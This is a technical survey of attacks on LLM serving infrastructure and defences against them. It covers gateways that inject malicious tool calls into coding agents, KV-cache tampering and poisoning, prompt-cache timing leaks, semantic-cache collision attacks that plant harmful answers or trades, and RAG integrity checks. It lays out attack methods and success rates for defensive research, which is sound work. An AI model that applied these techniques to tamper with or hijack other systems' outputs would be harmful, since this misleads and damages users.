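The coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked no malicious calls in any mode tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model. The malicious call came from the gateway, not the model, so the instruction did not affect it. Some modes ask a language model to review each action, but the review requests went through the same gateway. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their results apply to agents that run with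 little supervision.

They then added two defences to Claude Code. An approved list of websites and packages stopped 31–44% of the malicious calls, far fewer than the policy gate stopped in the earlier study. That study tested only downloads and package installations, whereas this one also included harmful edits to files, which such a list does not cover. Review by a language model stopped 39–64%, even though the reviewer had a direct connection that bypassed the gateway. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30–44% of the calls blocked by the list and 9–53% of those blocked by the reviewers.

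A developer might not notice the attack from the results. In tests with four models, Claude Code's task success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

### Signed replies

If the provider signed its replies, customers could detect whether any gateway had changed them. Liu, Shou and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool call and its inputs, the reason the model stopped, and a fresh random number from the customer. The customer's software would verify the signature before running the command. The random number would prevent a gateway from reusing an old signed reply. When their study came out in April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered such signatures for tool calls.

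Signed replies would not protect secrets, because the gateway would still read every request. The signed items also do not include the request, so a gateway could add "also install this package" to the customer's prompt and pass on the random number unchanged. The model might follow the added instruction, and the provider would then put a valid signature on the resulting tool call. To prevent this, the provider would also have to sign a hash of the request it received, which the customer could compare with a hash of the request they sent.

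Many agents receive replies piece by piece and may act on an early tool call before the rest arrives. A single signature at the end would come too late, so either the agent would have to wait for the full reply or the provider would have to sign each piece.

### AEGIS, a relay that the customer can verify

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a gateway that needs no help from the provider. Its relay, the small part that handles plaintext, runs in a TEE. The operator's ordinary software still identifies customers, chooses provider accounts and calculates bills.

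A request passes through AEGIS as follows:

1. A small program on the customer's computer asks the TEE for an attestation. It confirms that the TEE is running the expected code and that the attestation belongs to the current encrypted connection. If either test fails, it sends nothing.
2. The customer's request travels through the operator's machine in encrypted form, and the relay decrypts it inside the TEE.
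3. The relay asks the operator's software which account to use. The software replies with a provider's name and an access key, but it cannot supply a network address. The relay looks up the address in a fixed list that is part of the attested code.
4. The relay sends the request to the provider over a new encrypted connection and passes the reply back without changing a byte of either.
5. The relay tells the operator how many tokens the customer used.

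The order of the first two steps protects secrets. Other gateways that run in TEEs let customers verify the code only after sending their requests, by which time a dishonest operator may have read them.

The relay has 851 lines of code. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434. That gateway converts requests between formats and handles payments inside its TEE. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the relay to see whether customers could use coding agents to audit it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. These results are encouraging, but ten planted flaws in a small program are limited evidence that an agent would find a flaw that a skilled attacker had hidden.

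All four kinds of attack from *Your Agent Is Mine* succeeded against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS. For small requests, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a model call that took about a second. The same relay without a TEE added 3.7 milliseconds, so the TEE accounted for 2.0 milliseconds of the delay. Large requests take longer because the system has to encrypt and copy more data. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

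| Remedy | Can a hostile gateway change replies unnoticed? | Can it read requests? | Does the provider have to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by the customer | Yes, if the new command passes the checks | Yes | No |
| Signed replies | No, but it can change the request unless the signature covers it | Yes | Yes |
| AEGIS | No | No, but it learns sizes, timing and account details | No |

Customers can also connect directly to the provider. This removes the gateway from the TCB, but they lose the single account and automatic switching between providers.

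### What AEGIS leaks and assumes

The operator of an AEGIS gateway can still observe:

- the length of each request and reply, and the sizes of the encrypted pieces
- when each piece arrives, and whether a request fails, stops early or is tried again
- which customer sent the request, and which provider and account handled it
- the number of tokens used.

The size and timing of traffic can reveal information about its content. Xie and colleagues cite an attack that infers the length of each token in a streamed reply and uses those lengths to reconstruct some of the text. A gateway operator is better placed to do this than an ordinary eavesdropper, because it handles every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. The relay could pad each piece to a fixed size inside the TEE, where the operator could not switch the padding off, but the current version does not.

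The operator can still refuse or delay requests, so AEGIS leaves it in the TCB for availability. The operator also chooses among three destinations, and that choice can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per request.

For integrity and confidentiality, the customer relies on much more than the 851 lines:

- The TEE's hardware and its maker's attestation keys must be sound. AEGIS does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware or leaks through shared processor resources.
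- The relay must do what its audit concluded. Nobody has yet proved that it leaks nothing beyond the listed information.
- The software beneath the relay, the tools that build it, and the program on the customer's computer must work correctly.
- The authorities that issue website certificates must not give an attacker a certificate in a provider's name.
- Independent observers must monitor the public log in which the operator records each version of the code. Otherwise the log could show different versions to different customers.
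- The provider must be honest, because it reads the request and writes the reply.

One of the prototype's three destinations is OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway. For requests sent there, AEGIS protects the customer from the AEGIS operator, but OpenRouter can still read the request and change the reply.

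## Caches of a model's internal state

Prefix caching reuses the keys and values in a KV cache across requests that begin with the same text. Every request to the online shop's assistant, for example, starts with the shop's instructions, so the model needs to process them only once.

The target model uses cached keys and values as if it had computed them itself, so anyone who controls them can influence the reply without changing the prompt. Unlike a semantic cache, which returns a finished answer, a KV cache supplies numbers that people can't read.

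### How prefix caching works

The serving software vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, describe how it labels them. For each full block, it computes

hash of block i = H(hash of block i − 1, tokens of block i, extra keys).

The extra keys identify things such as attached images. Each block's hash also covers the previous block's hash, so two blocks normally get the same hash only if all the text before them matches too. This is necessary because a token's attention keys and values depend on the text before it. For example, the word "bank" has different keys and values after "river" than after "savings".

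When a request arrives, the scheduler looks up its blocks in order and reuses the cached ones until the first miss. The model then processes the rest of the prompt. A block table lists where each request's blocks are in memory, and requests with the same beginning read the same physical copy. When memory runs out, vLLM discards the least recently used blocks, so a frequently used block can stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

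Many operators also keep a shared store outside the workers (the processes that run the model) so that one worker can reuse what another has computed.

### Why inspection cannot verify a block

Qwen3-8B produces about 2.25 megabytes of keys and values for 16 tokens of text. Nobody can tell whether these numbers are right just by reading them. The shop could check a proposed order record by reading its parcel number, but the only direct way to check a cached block is to compute it again, which repeats the work the cache was meant to save.

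A system therefore has to rely on indirect evidence that nobody has altered the bytes, that a worker computed them for the same text and model settings, and that the requester is allowed to benefit from them.

### Altered bytes

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assumed an attacker who can read and write the cache in storage or in transit. They asked Qwen 3 models to explain espresso-making. Partway through the answer, they overwrote some of the cache with keys and values from a text about the life of stars. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 settings, and only when they overwrote every layer of the model. A third of the settings did this, and the answer changed topic in about 60% of them. The experiment used one question and one family of models, but it shows that write access to the cache can be enough to redirect an answer.

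A weaker attacker might change single bits. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory cells so quickly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to another program. Yamamoto and Matsuura considered an attacker who rents time on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the model. They flipped bits with software, so their experiments measure how much damage a successful flip would do, not how easily an attacker could cause one.

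Each cached number has 16 bits. At 13 of the 16 positions, flipping the bit almost always left the answers coherent but changed some of them. Depending on the position, one flip changed 20–92% of the answers to requests that used the damaged part of the cache. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests.

Most of these changes were harmless. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the results for one of the 13 positions.

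| Task | Correct answers that changed | Share of those changes that made the answer wrong | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 59% | 0.3% |

Even without a flip, processing requests in different groups changed the rounding, which made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong. A random flip therefore does little damage on average, but 11 of 30 flips made the model add a medical claim after it had correctly refused to give medical advice. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead of monitoring the answers.

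Their own check computes a hash when a block is complete, then recomputes and compares it at every cache hit. It took about 100 lines of code and caught all 120 bit flips in a test. It would still miss a flip that happens after the check but before the GPU reads the block. They measured a negligible slowdown on a machine whose processor and GPU shared one memory. On most servers, each check would have to copy the whole block from the GPU, so the slowdown may be larger. vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

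A hash reveals changes to a block only if the attacker cannot also change the hash. Someone who controls the whole store can replace both. The store in *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (2026) keeps a CRC32 checksum for each entry, which catches accidental damage, but anybody can compute a matching checksum for a forged entry. To detect forgery, the system needs a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

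*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes VeilKV, a design that encrypts each block and adds a MAC. Trusted code verifies the MAC before it decrypts the block. The MAC also covers a description of the block, including the model, the tokenizer, the preceding tokens, the layer and the sharing policy, so the check fails if a store returns a genuine block in the wrong place.

### Reads from the wrong block

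*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the block table rather than the cached bytes. Each entry in the table is the number of a physical block, and flipping one bit can change it to the number of another customer's block. That block still holds its original bytes, so a hash of them would match.

If the attacker's own entry changes, the model processes the victim's text as part of the attacker's prompt. In one test, the attacker asked about flu and received advice on stage 2 lung cancer, which was the victim's diagnosis. If the victim's entry changes, the model answers the victim using the attacker's text. A patient who reported crushing chest pain and a numb arm should have been told to seek help immediately, but received a reply about food and stress because the attacker had described mild pain with those causes.

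Across 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The figure depended on which of seven models answered and which of five AI judges rated the reply.

The attacker needs ordinary access to the service and a program running on the same physical machine, whose memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Wang and colleagues ran real Rowhammer attacks on the CPU version of vLLM. In attempts limited to 90 minutes each, they leaked text in 3 of 10 and altered a reply in 8 of 10. However, they used privileged software to place the block table in vulnerable memory, and they paused the model while flipping bits. Without the privileged software, placement succeeded in only 36 of 302 tries. The experiment shows that the hardware fault can have these effects, but an ordinary customer would find the attack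 much harder.

vLLM's maintainers confirmed this vulnerability. They and the developers of Sonar, a related system, wrote patches that keep a separate record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before use. Operators can also give each customer a separate copy of the serving system, but then customers can no longer share cached text or processing time.

### Incomplete cache keys

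A cache can also return uncorrupted data that belongs to a different request. vLLM used to label cache blocks with Python's built-in hash function. According to *CVE-2025-25183* in the US National Vulnerability Database, part of that function's behaviour became predictable in Python 3.12. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could look for a different prompt with the same hash and send it first. Users of the original prompt would then get keys and values computed from the attacker's text. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the problem.

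A cryptographic hash prevents such collisions if the system keeps enough of its bits. The CXL store keeps only 64, so an attacker could find two colliding blocks after about 2³² (4 billion) attempts. Matching one particular existing block would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts.

Even a perfect hash fails if its input leaves out something that affects the keys and values. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found this problem in all three of the connectors they examined, which link vLLM to a shared store. vLLM's own cache distinguishes between adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights for a particular task or customer. The connectors build their lookup keys from the tokens and a few facts about the model, but leave out the adapter and the version and numerical precision of the weights.

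As a result, a worker using one adapter can load keys and values that another adapter produced. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to give opposite labels to reviews. When one loaded the other's cached state, its accuracy on 100 reviews fell from 94% to 64%. Ordinary requests for the same text were enough to cause this, without an attacker.

When a standard model and its instruction-tuned version shared cached state, accuracy stayed at 94%. Differences in weight precision changed the wording of answers but caused no measurable loss of accuracy. However, mixing incompatible number formats for the cached state reduced accuracy on reasoning questions to zero.

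How often these errors occur depends on how the operator distributes requests. In one artificial workload, 1.5% of requests received state from the wrong configuration, and in another, 83.5% did. Software updates are especially risky because a new worker starts with an empty local cache and relies on the shared store. In one update test, a new worker loaded the old model's state for all 100 requests. Its accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% when the keys distinguished the versions.

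### The provenance contract

Song and colleagues propose two rules for cache keys, which they call the KV provenance contract:

- If two configurations produce different keys and values for the same tokens, their cache keys must differ.
- If two requests may not share cached state, their cache keys must differ, even if the state would be identical.

To follow these rules, the system lists every relevant setting and gives each an identity. It then computes

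cache key = f(tokens, H(enc(identity₁, …, identityₙ))).

The function enc joins the identities and writes the length of each one first, so that "ab" followed by "c" cannot be confused with "a" followed by "bc". H is a cryptographic hash, and f is the method the store already uses to make keys.

Each identity must be the same on every worker and must change when the thing it identifies changes. A file name does not meet this requirement. The serving system SGLang identified adapters by name and location, so when Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's file, the new adapter loaded the old one's state. Hashing the file's contents fixed this. The system must also record the settings a worker actually uses, since a launch option such as "auto" can select different settings on different machines. The scheduler that looks up a block and the worker that stores it must compute the same key, or every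 lookup will miss.

Song and colleagues added the contract to vLLM and SGLang. It prevented all the incorrect reuse in their tests and still allowed correct reuse. Computing the extra hash took 12.7 microseconds per request, and any change in response time was too small to measure reliably. The main drawback is the extra storage required. Four incompatible configurations needed 856 megabytes, up from 214 when they wrongly shared entries. When the store was too small to hold all their entries, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

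Developers can test whether the cache key omits a setting by changing that setting, keeping the tokens fixed, and checking whether the cached numbers change while the key stays the same. This test covers only the settings that somebody has thought to list.

### Reuse after different text

Some systems reuse a passage's keys and values wherever the passage appears, even after different text. This helps when many prompts contain the same documents in different orders. But the cached state depends on the text that came before the passage when a worker first processed it, and the cache key doesn't include that text. Even without an attacker, this reuse lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the question set HotpotQA from 73% to 58%. Developers usually recover the lost accuracy by recomputing the keys and values of 10–20% of the tokens in the new context.

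*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an ordinary user can exploit a cache shared between users. The attacker sends a query that contains a short, optimised string followed by a common passage, such as a company's answers to frequent questions. The system caches the passage's keys and values, which now carry the influence of the string. When another user's prompt includes the same passage, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, although the prompt contains nothing hostile.

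The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average when the attacker had a copy of the model. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the string on one model and used it on others, it produced the chosen answer in 9–46% of cases. The attacker also has to get the passage into the cache before an honest user does, which is difficult for very popular text.

Recomputing more tokens weakens the attack but does not stop it. With half of the tokens recomputed, it still succeeded about 39% of the time. Recomputing 80% reduced this to 11.5–13%, with about 3.5 to 4 times the overhead of recomputing 20%. A MAC would not help, because an honest worker computed the poisoned state and would have given it a valid tag.

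Zhang and colleagues argue that exact-prefix reuse is immune to this attack because the cached state is what the model would have computed from the user's own prompt. An operator who wants more reuse can process each document separately before caching it, so no earlier text can influence its keys and values.

### Who may reuse a block

Sharing a cached block can reveal a secret even if the block is correct. A cache hit makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner, so an attacker can send a guessed prompt and measure the delay. A short delay suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

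In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of thousands of random letters from one account. They then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another account and compared its response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

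Gateways can undo such repairs. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly. But the gateway OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests through its own account with each provider, so the provider treats them all as one customer. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported a cache hit in every test between two different customers, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of tests. Fireworks' response times also showed that customers were sharing a cache. The caches were separate again when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

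Fahey's tests recognised long prompts that the tester already knew. Reconstructing an unknown prompt would require many guesses, and he did not attempt it.

vLLM offers a defence called a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Since each hash includes the previous one, a different salt changes the hash of every block, and requests with different salts cannot share anything. The salt is off by default, and the connectors that Song and colleagues examined dropped it. In their test, an attacker using another worker could tell which of 100 possible prompts a salted victim had sent 93% of the time. Heavy load on the store hid the signal.

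Completely separating customers' caches can delay responses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CACHEPRUNE* that the wait for the first token of a response to a 10,000-token prompt could be up to 14 times longer when customers could not share cached text. Much of this delay is avoidable, because most of a typical prompt may be public. In one dataset they examined, users' own words made up only 8.8% of the text.

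*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) therefore proposes adding the salt at the point where customers' prompts begin to differ. The shop's customers could share the cached instructions, but everything after the instructions would be private to each customer. This requires somebody to decide where the shared part ends, and the system must know which customer sent each request.

Other designs allow more sharing but rely on weaker checks. Wu and colleagues use a privacy detector to exclude sensitive words from sharing, so any name the detector misses can leak. *Mirage* (2026) shares everything and disguises response times when it detects somebody probing the cache, so it protects users only from probing it detects.

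### Removing the store from the TCB

By combining these measures, an operator could take a shared store out of the TCB for integrity and much of confidentiality.

| Property | Measures | What a hostile store can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Complete cache keys, a MAC on every block, and recomputation when a check fails | Choose between a hit and a miss, which may change rounding |
| Confidentiality | Encryption, separate keys for each customer's private text, and secret hashing | Observe sizes, timing and repeated use |
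| Availability | Enough hardware to process every prompt without the cache | Remove the time saved |

For integrity, the MAC must cover the block's cache key and position as well as its bytes. Before checking the MAC, the worker must copy the block into memory that the store cannot write to, or the store could change the block after the check. A hostile store could return an old copy of a block, but if the cache key is complete, that copy contains the same numbers apart from rounding differences.

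Encrypting the blocks is not enough to keep prompts confidential if the cache key is an ordinary hash of the prompt, because the store's operator can hash guessed prompts and look for a match. The workers can prevent this by including a secret value in the hash. VeilKV comes close to the full combination, but its prototype only simulates the hardware that would protect its secret keys. It also assumes that nobody can restore an old version of the ledger it uses to prevent the reuse of request numbers.

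A MAC shows that a worker with the secret key wrote a block, but not that the worker computed it correctly. One compromised worker could therefore poison the cache for all the others, so every worker that can write to the store stays in the TCB.

Spot recomputation can help detect a faulty worker. To test one block, a trusted worker takes the earlier cached blocks as given and recomputes only that block's 16 tokens. If every block follows correctly from the ones before it, the whole prefix is correct. Like any random audit, this works best against persistent errors, such as a wrong block in shared instructions, and gives weak protection to a customer whom the attacker targets only once.

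Spot checks by recomputation also have to tolerate rounding differences, so they could miss a flip in the lowest bit of a number. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's first study, a single such flip changed about 20% of answers. Spot checks therefore cannot replace the MAC.

Even with these measures, the GPU's memory remains in the TCB. The model reads the cached blocks for every token it generates, and verifying a MAC on each read would be far too slow. Checking the blocks once, when the request starts, would miss any fault that occurs later. Error-correcting memory, checks on the block table and separate machines for different customers reduce this risk.

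The code that derives cache keys also stays in the TCB, for both integrity and confidentiality. If it omits the adapter from the key, a block computed with the wrong adapter will still pass the MAC check. If it fails to distinguish between two customers, they can detect each other's prompts. An unnecessary item in the key only reduces reuse, so developers who are unsure whether a setting affects the cached keys and values can safely include it.

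## Caches that reuse finished answers

A semantic cache responds to a question by returning the finished answer to an earlier, similar one. The target model never runs, so it cannot correct a wrong match. With prefix caching, the target model still generates every reply.

Customers often share such a cache, and anyone who can ask a question can add an answer to it. An attacker can therefore choose what other customers read. Proposed checks stop many of these attacks, but they are statistical and can't guarantee that they will stop every one. A shared semantic cache therefore stays in the TCB for integrity, and each customer's answers depend on every other customer behaving well.

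### Matching by meaning

The cache uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For each new question, the cache finds the stored question with the closest vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. If the cosine reaches a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the target model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it with the question.

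GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, has a default threshold of 0.8, according to *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). AWS, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba offer similar caches to their cloud customers.

Similar questions, such as "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", can need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, found that a cache with a loose similarity threshold gave wrong answers to 11–34% of requests, even without an attacker. These figures are somewhat too high because some of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

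A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. *vCache* (2025) showed that correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily in similarity, so its system learns a separate threshold for each stored question. Even so, when *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) capped the error rate at 1%, vCache could answer only 0.4–14% of requests from the cache, depending on the dataset. The paper's own method answered 4–17%. A 1% cap on the overall error rate would still allow everyone who asks a particular rare question to get a wrong answer.

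### Similarity and collision resistance

In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with probability 1/2. Somebody looking for two inputs with the same hash therefore learns nothing from a near miss. With an embedding model, a small change to the text usually moves the vector only a little. This lets paraphrases match, but it also lets an attacker edit a text step by step and see whether each edit brings it closer to a target.

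Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe this as a conflict between hit rate and collision resistance, and they prove a lower bound on false hits. For one stored answer, let B be the set of questions for which it is wrong, and let h be the probability that a new question matches it. Then

P(question in B | match) ≥ 1 − P(question not in B)/h.

The proof relies only on the fact that a stored answer cannot be correctly matched to more questions than it fits. Suppose the shop's stored answer about delivery times fits 2% of customers' questions, but a loose threshold matches it to 5% of them. Then at least 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 60% of those matches are wrong.

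If only 2% of questions matched, the bound would be zero, even if every match were wrong. The evidence that collisions are easy to find comes from experiments, not from the bound, which does not account for attackers or embedding models.

### Collision attacks

The attacker picks a question that other people are likely to ask, such as "How do I return a parcel?". They then write a request that makes the target model produce a harmful answer and whose vector is close to that of the chosen question. The cache stores the harmful answer under this request and serves it to the next customer who asks about returning a parcel. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and can prepare the request on their own computer with a public embedding model.

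Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this attack with 50 ordinary questions and a collection of malicious instructions. On GPTCache, 86.9% of the questions matched a planted entry, and 81.1% of the replies followed the planted instruction. The hit rate was 85.8% on a second type of cache, which reuses keys and values for similar text. The attack also reached 81% on AWS's service and 88% on Azure's.

Wu, Wang and colleagues independently attacked the AWS, Azure and Alibaba caches and succeeded more than 80% of the time on each. The attack also worked when victims worded the question differently from the attacker. On GPTCache, entries made without knowledge of the embedding model matched 96% of reworded versions. The attack failed more often when the cache already held very similar questions from honest users. Raising the similarity threshold had little effect until it passed 0.95, where the cache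 becomes much less useful. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating.

An attacker who does not know which embedding model a cache uses can guess. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prepared requests on one of four models and tried them on the others:

| Model used to prepare the attack | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The same model as the cache | 92–94% |
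| A model that behaves similarly (MiniLM and GTE, or E5 and BGE) | 79–87% |
| One of the other two models | 50–60% |

Agents are at greater risk because their caches may store tool calls. In a test on tool use, the cache returned the planted entry in 90.6% of attacks. The agent chose the right tool in 8.7% of tasks, down from 93.2%, and 3.2% of its answers were correct, down from 87%. In a separate demonstration, the attacker planted a reply containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another customer asked a financial agent about market news, the agent sold that customer's shares.

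### LaCache's check on the answer

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, add a downstream check. The attacker controls the stored question, but cannot control what the target model would write in reply to another customer. LaCache therefore compares the stored answer with the beginning of a fresh one:

1. The cache looks for a similar stored question in the usual way.
2. If it finds one, a model writes the first k tokens of a new answer to the customer's question. In the main tests, k was 20.
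3. The cache embeds these tokens and the first k tokens of the stored answer, then compares the two vectors.
4. If they are similar enough, the customer gets the stored answer. Otherwise the target model writes a full reply.

Liang and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. Let y be the genuine answer and y* the planted one, and let yₖ and y*ₖ be their first k tokens. Let d be the distance between the vectors of two texts, and m the length of the shorter answer. The probability that the matching rule accepts two texts further apart than δ₂ must be below p₂. C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

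- Semantic separability: the two answers are far apart, so d(y, y*) > δ₂/C.
- Prefix coherency: their openings are far apart too, so d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > ε^(m−k) × d(y, y*).

If both assumptions hold and k > m − ⌊log_ε C⌋, the check rejects the planted answer with probability at least 1 − p₂. The assumptions together imply that the openings are more than ε^(m−k) × δ₂/C apart, and the condition on k makes this bound at least δ₂.

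That condition is hard to meet. With ε = 0.9 and C = 0.5, ⌊log_ε C⌋ is 6, so the check must read at least 195 tokens of a 200-token answer. If ε is very close to 1, the check can read just a short opening, but then the second assumption already requires the openings to differ nearly as much as the full answers.

Both assumptions can fail. Suppose the planted answer about returns matches the shop's genuine answer except for the last line, which sends customers to the attacker's website for their refund. The first 20 tokens of the two answers are identical, so the distance between them is zero and the planted answer passes the check.

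A single wrong word near the start can also get through. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine opening. A claim that water boils at 80°C at sea level scored 0.827. Both scores are well above the 0.70 threshold used with the same models. Raising the threshold far enough to reject them would also reject many good matches, since a tenth of honest rewordings scored below 0.734.

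Liang and colleagues report that the assumptions held for most planted answers in their data. But those answers, such as refusals or advertisements, were usually quite different from the genuine ones. In more than half of the pairs, at least one answer had 20 tokens or fewer.

### Tests of LaCache

The table shows how often the cache returned a stored answer in the main configuration. The attack rows include only cases where the attacker had already got the target model to produce the harmful answer.

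| Stored request | Ordinary semantic cache | LaCache |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction with text that imitates an unrelated question | 80% | 0% |
| The victim's question, plus an instruction to print the harmful answer | 91% | 4% |
| The same, plus an instruction to ignore the question | 95% | 1% |
| The victim's question, plus false background information | 97% | 14% |
| Honest rewording of the customer's question | 100% | 93% |

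With other models, LaCache kept 85–90% of honest matches. Liang and colleagues estimate that if every honest match passes, LaCache saves 73–97% as much computing time as an ordinary semantic cache.

They also tried attacks designed to defeat LaCache. Optimising the request against both checks at once succeeded in none of 200 attempts for one type of attack and in 4 of 200 for another. Telling the target model to write the standard answer first and then add the attacker's statement was simpler and worked better. This succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts (17%), and in about 15% without any optimised text.

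In 29 of the 34 successes, the customer would have seen the full genuine answer before the harmful addition, which often contradicted it. Liang and colleagues argue that such replies are implausible and fall outside their guarantee. That is reasonable for false facts, but an attacker can add a link or a tool call without contradicting the answer.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested LaCache on fluent planted answers that differed from the truth mainly in a name or date. They set every defence to reject about 5% of honest matches. LaCache blocked all the attacks that imitated unrelated questions, but only 37–39% of the fluent ones. The Sydney example suggests the same weakness.

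Their own defence instead deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the customer's question. If it is, and the deleted part seems to have influenced the stored answer, the cache rejects the match. This blocked 82–98% of planted entries and took at most about 0.1 milliseconds per hit. When attackers knew the rules and could see their scores, the defence reduced their success rate from 26% to 2.5%. Attackers who also knew the victim's exact wording still succeeded 8.7% of the time.

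This defence requires the cache to store everything the attacker wrote. If it stores only the last message of a conversation, the attacker can put the malicious instruction in an earlier one.

### A drafter used as a checker

LaCache can save time by having a small draft model write the fresh opening. In exact speculative decoding, a properly constrained drafter cannot affect the reply because the target model checks every token. LaCache, however, uses the drafter's tokens to help determine whether the customer gets the stored answer. Unless the target model verifies those tokens first, the drafter is in the TCB for integrity.

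If the drafter's supplier has also planted a false answer about returns, it can train the drafter to begin replies about returns with that answer's opening. The two openings then match, so the target model never writes its own. Even a drafter that nobody has tampered with can let a false answer through if it makes the same mistake, for example by writing "Sydney" itself.

Liang and colleagues' timings include the target model's verification of the drafted tokens, but the rule they describe accepts a token if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the drafter reported. A hostile drafter could therefore get its tokens accepted by reporting tiny probabilities. To take the drafter out of the TCB for integrity, the system should keep only the tokens to which the target model gives the highest probability, and compare the openings after this verification.

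The target model can instead write the opening without a drafter. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this took 108.5 milliseconds, compared with 68.6 milliseconds when it used its built-in drafting module.

The embedding model stays in the TCB either way. If a hostile model gave every text the same vector, every question would match and every opening would pass.

### Separate caches and exact matching

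Giving each customer a separate cache prevents one customer from planting answers for another. It doesn't prevent accidental mismatches, and the operator loses most of the savings because, as Wu, Wang and colleagues point out, one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of Azure OpenAI API requests* shows how to divide the cache by subscription, but the setting is optional. If one subscription serves an app with many users, those users still share answers.

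With exact matching, customers still share the cache, but it reuses an answer only for an identical request. The key is a cryptographic hash that, as in prefix caching, must cover everything that affects the answer. An attacker can then affect only customers who send the same request, and those customers receive an answer that the target model generated for that request.

An attacker still has some influence if the target model samples its answers at random. Suppose the model answers a particular question wrongly 5% of the time. An attacker can ask the question each time the stored answer expires, until the cache stores a wrong one. Everyone who sends that request then gets the wrong answer until it expires. Exact matching also misses every rewording, so it saves much less work than matching by meaning.

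An operator can instead keep matching by meaning but restrict who may add answers. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a design that includes a store of answers selected in advance. If the shop returned only answers its staff had approved, no customer could plant a new one. A collision could still return the wrong approved answer, such as delivery times for a question about refunds. Staff would also have to keep the answers up to date.

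## Retrieved documents and the search that finds them

If no cached answer fits, the shop's assistant searches the shop's documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The reply can go wrong if somebody tampered with a document, if the search returned the wrong ones, or if a genuine document is false. Trust in retrieved text therefore rests on four separate claims:

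| Claim | Available check |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the document | Hashes, MACs and signatures |
| The search service ran the agreed search | Repeating the search, or a cryptographic proof |
| The search left out nothing relevant | Only relative to a fixed index and ranking rule |
| The document is true | None in general |

### Unaltered documents

A shop that stores its documents with an outside company can attach a MAC to each passage, as with KV cache blocks. *Privacy-Aware RAG* (2025) describes a system that does this and verifies the MAC before decrypting a passage. The MAC should also cover the document's name and version, or the storage company could pass off last year's returns policy as this year's.

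Only somebody with the secret key can verify a MAC. For other readers, the shop can publish a Merkle tree. It hashes every passage, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single "root" hash remains, which it signs. To prove that a passage belongs to the collection, the storage company sends the passage and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reader recomputes the root. For a million passages, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An old root still has a valid signature, so readers also need a reliable way to learn which root is current.

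### Checking the search

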